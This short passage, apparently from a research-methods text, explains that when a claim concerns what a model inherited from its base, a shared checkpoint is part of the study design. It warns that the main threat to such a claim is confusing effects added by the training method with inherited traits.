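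If the claim is about what a model took from its base, as in the reasoning study, a shared checkpoint is part of the design. The main threat to such a claim is mistaking something the method added to the base model for something inherited.
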